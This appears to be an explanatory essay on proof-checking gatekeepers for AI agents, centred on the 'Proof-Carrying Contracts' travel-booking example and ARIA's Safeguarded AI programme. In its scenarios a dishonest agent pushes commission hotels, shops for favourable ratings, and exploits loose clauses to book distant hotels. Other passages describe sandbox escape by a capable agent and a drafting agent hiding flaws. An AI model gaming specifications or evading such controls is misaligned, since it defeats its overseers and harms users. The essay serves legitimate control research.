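Alignment researchers are most suspicious of assumptions about an AI's goals, because good behaviour in tests doesn't show that they are true. Some researchers have therefore designed guarantees meant to hold even if the AI is hostile.

### A gate between the AI and the world

Omohundro later explained that the approach he and Tegmark proposed doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's reasoning. The AI may run any computation, but to have any effect it must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails. Dalrymple and colleagues put a similar gate between the AI and the world. They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes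 verification again.

The AI's motives don't matter to the gatekeeper because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a known liar says that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying them.

One participant in a 2024 online discussion thought that requiring such proofs would almost certainly leave an AI unable to compete with unrestricted ones, even after a huge effort to improve verification. Omohundro held that an AI that can't supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. Both could be right. The proof requirement would then work, but few companies would adopt it unless a law made them.

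*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a simpler kind of gate that needs no proofs while it runs. A language model may only propose actions from a fixed list, and an ordinary program checks each proposal against a written policy. If the program is correct and nothing bypasses it, no output from the model can trigger a forbidden action. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". Whoever writes the policy still has to work out whether the permitted actions are safe in combination, since an agent allowed to make payments of up to €500 can empty an account by making enough of them.

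### A travel agent that can't overspend

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi avoid the need for such a policy. People state what must remain true, and before each action the agent has to prove that the action will keep it true.

Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour the agency. The contract has three clauses. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. With x for the records of the task, the clauses are

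x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h.

The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a separate €300 that the agency will earn for finishing the job. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews.

In the paper's sample session, the agent is dishonest. It asks to book Hotel Belvedere for €260 because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The agent has to prove that the clauses will hold throughout the booking, and the Airlock itself writes that statement. Belvedere has no rating yet, so the statement is false and no proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then turns to Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night there for €900.

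Next, someone claiming to be from the visa office emails to ask for the passport. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's. It also blocks the agent from collecting the €300 before the visa is granted. Once the trip is booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the job is done, and the agency gets its money without further approval from the family. The Airlock has no information about the commission and doesn't detect that the email is fraudulent.

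Each tool comes with a model of its possible effects. Write D(a, s, s′) if, according to the model, action a could take the records from state s to state s′, and C(s) if the clauses hold in s. For every state s that obeys the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove

∃s′ D(a, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D(a, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)).

The right-hand part covers every reply the hotel might give, including a refusal or no answer, and the time when the booking is in progress. The left-hand part requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without the left-hand part, an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, just as any component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never be true.

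Finding a proof takes time, and the records may change in the meantime. The Airlock runs a control routine between the agent's actions, for instance to check the deadline. The agent therefore states how many of these control steps its proof allows for, and the request expires if more have passed.

A limit on total spending doesn't require a limit on each payment. After spending €900, the agent can prove that a second night at the same price is acceptable, because the total would be €1,800. That leaves €200 for the third night. If no hotel with a good enough rating costs that little, the agent can't finish the job. After 30 days the Airlock closes the contract and returns the €300, and the family has paid for two nights of a three-night trip. Every clause held throughout, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent does nothing the clauses forbid, not that it books the whole trip.

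### From the records to the world

All of this concerns only the records, but the family cares about its actual money and passport. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the world also stays safe under six assumptions. If a seventh assumption, isolation, also holds, the result applies to every possible agent.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs that are valid under the agreed rules |
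| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that can happen to the records while the tool runs |
| Start and control | The contract starts in a state that obeys the clauses, and the Airlock's own routine preserves them |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as designed and performs exactly the action whose proof it checked |
| Fidelity | The records remain a valid description of the world |
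| Adequacy | If the records describe the world and obey the clauses, the world is safe |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the records and the world only through the checked channel |

Write w for the state of the world and ρ(w, s) for "the records s validly describe w". The first four assumptions ensure that C(s) holds at every moment, and fidelity ensures the same for ρ(w, s). Adequacy is the step from there to safety:

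ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

So Safe(w) holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests.

For the budget, "validly describe" can mean that the family's actual charges never exceed the recorded commitments. If this clause holds and the records show €1,900, the family pays at most €1,900. But if a hotel charges €150 more than the agreed maximum, the family pays €2,050 while the records show €1,900. Fidelity has then failed, and the Airlock cannot detect the failure from its records.

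A payment tool can be designed to make fidelity easier to establish. The Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it, and keeps the record even if no reply arrives. If it waited for a reply before recording the instruction, a lost message could leave a real charge out of the records. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about a company, which is that the payment provider will respect the limit on each instruction.

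Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If a hotel confirms a family's room on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, "the hotel sent a confirmation on Monday" is still true, but "the family has a room" no longer is. Similarly, *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system whose proofs depend on the records it uses. The system checks an AI's answers to factual questions in Lean and treats whatever a tool returns as an axiom, so a wrong figure in a database can lead to a valid proof of a wrong answer.

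Errors in the proof checker are again probably the smallest concern. Lean's developers (2026) list four independently written versions of the small program that checks Lean proofs, and note that disagreements between versions can expose bugs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using more than one checker for the same reason.

The paper describes its machine-checked proofs in a single paragraph. Its code repository contains the definitions and proofs in Lean 4 and links them to the paper's results, with the assumptions stated. Lean has therefore checked that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't check whether a particular payment provider respects its limits or a particular installation isolates its agent.

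For those conditions, Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list everything the guarantee depends on in a tree. For each entry, they record whether they have a proof, who is responsible, what they have done to reduce the risk, or that they accept the risk. Someone is then accountable for each listed assumption, which meets one of the earlier tests for whether moving a safety problem into an assumption counts as progress.

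### Why the agent's motives drop out

None of the seven assumptions is about what the agent wants. This is unsurprising for the assumptions about the checker and the Airlock's own routine, but it takes an argument to show that coverage and fidelity don't depend on the agent's goals. If an agent could change the records or the world directly while a tool was running, the tool's model would have to include everything that agent might do. Engineers would then need to know the agent's intentions, or else allow for so many possibilities that no action could ever pass.

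Isolation removes this problem. Ciliberto and colleagues compare two situations. In one, an agent α is present while a tool runs. In the other, which they call a reference execution, the same tool runs with the same input, but none of the agent's processes is running. Under isolation, the agent contributes only the input, which it can't alter once the tool has started. Anything that can happen with the agent present can therefore also happen without it:

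Eᵅ(a, s, s′) ⇒ E*(a, s, s′),

where Eᵅ lists the changes that are possible with agent α present, and E* those that are possible in a reference execution. Engineers can study the tools with no agent running at all, and what they establish about coverage and fidelity carries over to every agent, including hostile ones.

This improves on guarantees that assume an AI will behave in use as it did in tests. The same proof holds if the family replaces a trustworthy agent with a treacherous one.

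The agent's abilities still matter, because isolation is a claim about what the agent can't do. The same isolation assumption is harder to justify when the agent is much better at computer security than the people who built the sandbox, and evidence that was good enough for a less capable agent may no longer be sufficient.

Motives also affect how much harm a mistake does, as they did with the heated tank. Ciliberto and colleagues make this point about adequacy, writing that an agent which optimises within the clauses will push towards cases where the clauses differ from the intended protection. So the theorem doesn't require a well-meaning agent, but the family is much better off with one if any of the assumptions is slightly wrong.

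### Clauses that miss the point

A proof can establish only part of adequacy. It can show that the clauses imply a formal definition of Safe, but only the family can decide whether that definition captures what they wanted.

The printed travel contract shows how easily a formal goal can fail to match what the user wants. Its goal is a granted visa and a booking for each of the three nights, where a booking consists of a hotel, a night and an amount. The formula doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city. An agent could book three highly rated hotels hundreds of kilometres apart, prove that it had achieved the goal, and collect the €300. Ciliberto and colleagues themselves give a similar example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match.

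They suggest using AI agents to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for absurd outcomes that the contract would allow. The agents could then show the family the three distant hotels before they sign. This should catch many errors, but the drafting agent's motives now matter, because a dishonest agent could leave out the worst example. Reviewed templates for common contracts would reduce the risk, since many people would have looked for gaps in the same text. A contract may also suit both parties but harm somebody else. The paper leaves other institutions to decide which contracts to allow.

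### Verdicts from another model

No formula can express whether a hotel suits a family, so the contract leaves this judgment to the rating model, and the parties agree to treat its rating as true. The agent proves only that the record contains a rating of at least 7, so the hotel may still be bad.

Keeping the first answer stops the agent from asking about the same hotel until it gets a favourable score, but the agent can still choose which hotels to ask about. Suppose the agency earns commission from 20 poor hotels, and the model wrongly gives a poor hotel a passing score of 7 or more one time in 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Hotels can also write their descriptions to get higher scores from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the model on borderline and adversarial cases, and limiting repeated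 attempts to get a favourable verdict.

The contract therefore still assumes that an AI, the rating model, has good judgement, although it assumes nothing about the travel agent's character. This assumption is easier to check, because the rating model does one narrow task and people can compare its answers with their own. Checking becomes harder as the questions get broader. If the contract asked a model whether a plan was "safe for humanity", ensuring a reliable answer would require solving nearly all of the alignment problem.

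### Effects on people through language

The travel agent has five tools, which let it get a hotel rated, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. None of them lets it write freely to a person, so the contract hardly has to cover persuasion.

The paper does include a general tool for sending documents. In its simplest form, the agent may send document d to recipient r exactly when

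(d, r) ∈ Allowed.

This controls who receives what, but not what the recipient believes or does after reading it. More detailed clauses could limit a message's length or keep passport numbers out of it, but checking a clause such as "the message doesn't mislead the reader" would require a model of the reader or another AI's judgment. The same gap appeared in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, where most of the attacks that got past the contracts worked through what the agent told its user.

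A chatbot acts through its replies. A gatekeeper would make the chatbot useless by withholding them, so it has to assess how they will affect the people who read them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* handles payments and bookings well because their relevant effects fit into a short record, unlike the effects of a conversation. This is consistent with Ammann's concession that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't suit chatbots.

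### ARIA's programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is paying for a £59 million programme that grew out of the gatekeeper idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann says the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

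The first big change came in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to fund a team to train specialised AI for this work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

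Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects are continuing. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives the reason that the plan had depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, a hypothesis it now considers false.

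A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. If anyone can download a dangerous model and run it without a gate, proofs about the gated ones offer little protection. Verified software instead protects the systems an AI might attack. A proof that a firewall admits only permitted traffic holds whatever the attacker's goals are, even if nobody has isolated the attacker. The proof does rest on assumptions about the attacker's powers and the hardware, and the firewall protects only what is behind it.

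A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack those components. In August, ARIA moved the research area laid out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The move did not affect current funding. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann lists the AI's goals among the questions her team is still trying to answer, because how much AI can help them depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She expects human trust to be based increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which a proof checker can't validate, and is funding tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in them.

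### From papers to demonstrations

For verified software, Hatfield-Dodds's 2025 complaint that the approach is vaporware was already weak and is now out of date. Ammann points to an earlier programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. By November 2025, AI systems had written programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, according to *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark 2025). Tegmark's team was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. The AI-written proofs about the xv6 operating system have since gone well beyond short programming tasks.

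Lean's developers present another result, a theorem that compressing any data in the zlib format and then decompressing it gives back the original, provided the data fits within the chosen size limit. The guarantee is conditional, but any programmer can check the condition. The requirement that data come back unchanged is the kind that was missing when an AI-written database failed to keep its values.

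There is less evidence for gatekeepers that control an AI's actions. ContrAgent, the program of Xiao and colleagues, has measured results on customer-service tasks, but it checks calls against written rules and doesn't require proofs from the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* does require proofs, and it comes with code and machine-checked theorems. But its travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, and the paper reports no trial of how often real agents can find the proofs in time or finish useful work. Ciliberto and colleagues say that such a trial should count rejected calls as well as violations, so that a gatekeeper can't score well by refusing everything.

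Guarantees for physical systems are further behind. One ARIA project has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with industrial partners. This is sensible preparation, but the project doesn't yet have an AI running a supply chain under a guarantee.

Hatfield-Dodds had already proposed a test that both sides liked. In 2024 he offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. He and a supporter agreed that he wins if there is no such design by the end of 2026, or if fewer than three working copies exist. The supporter wins if experts have seriously tried to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed. Another participant said that much of the difficulty would be in defining "pick a lock".
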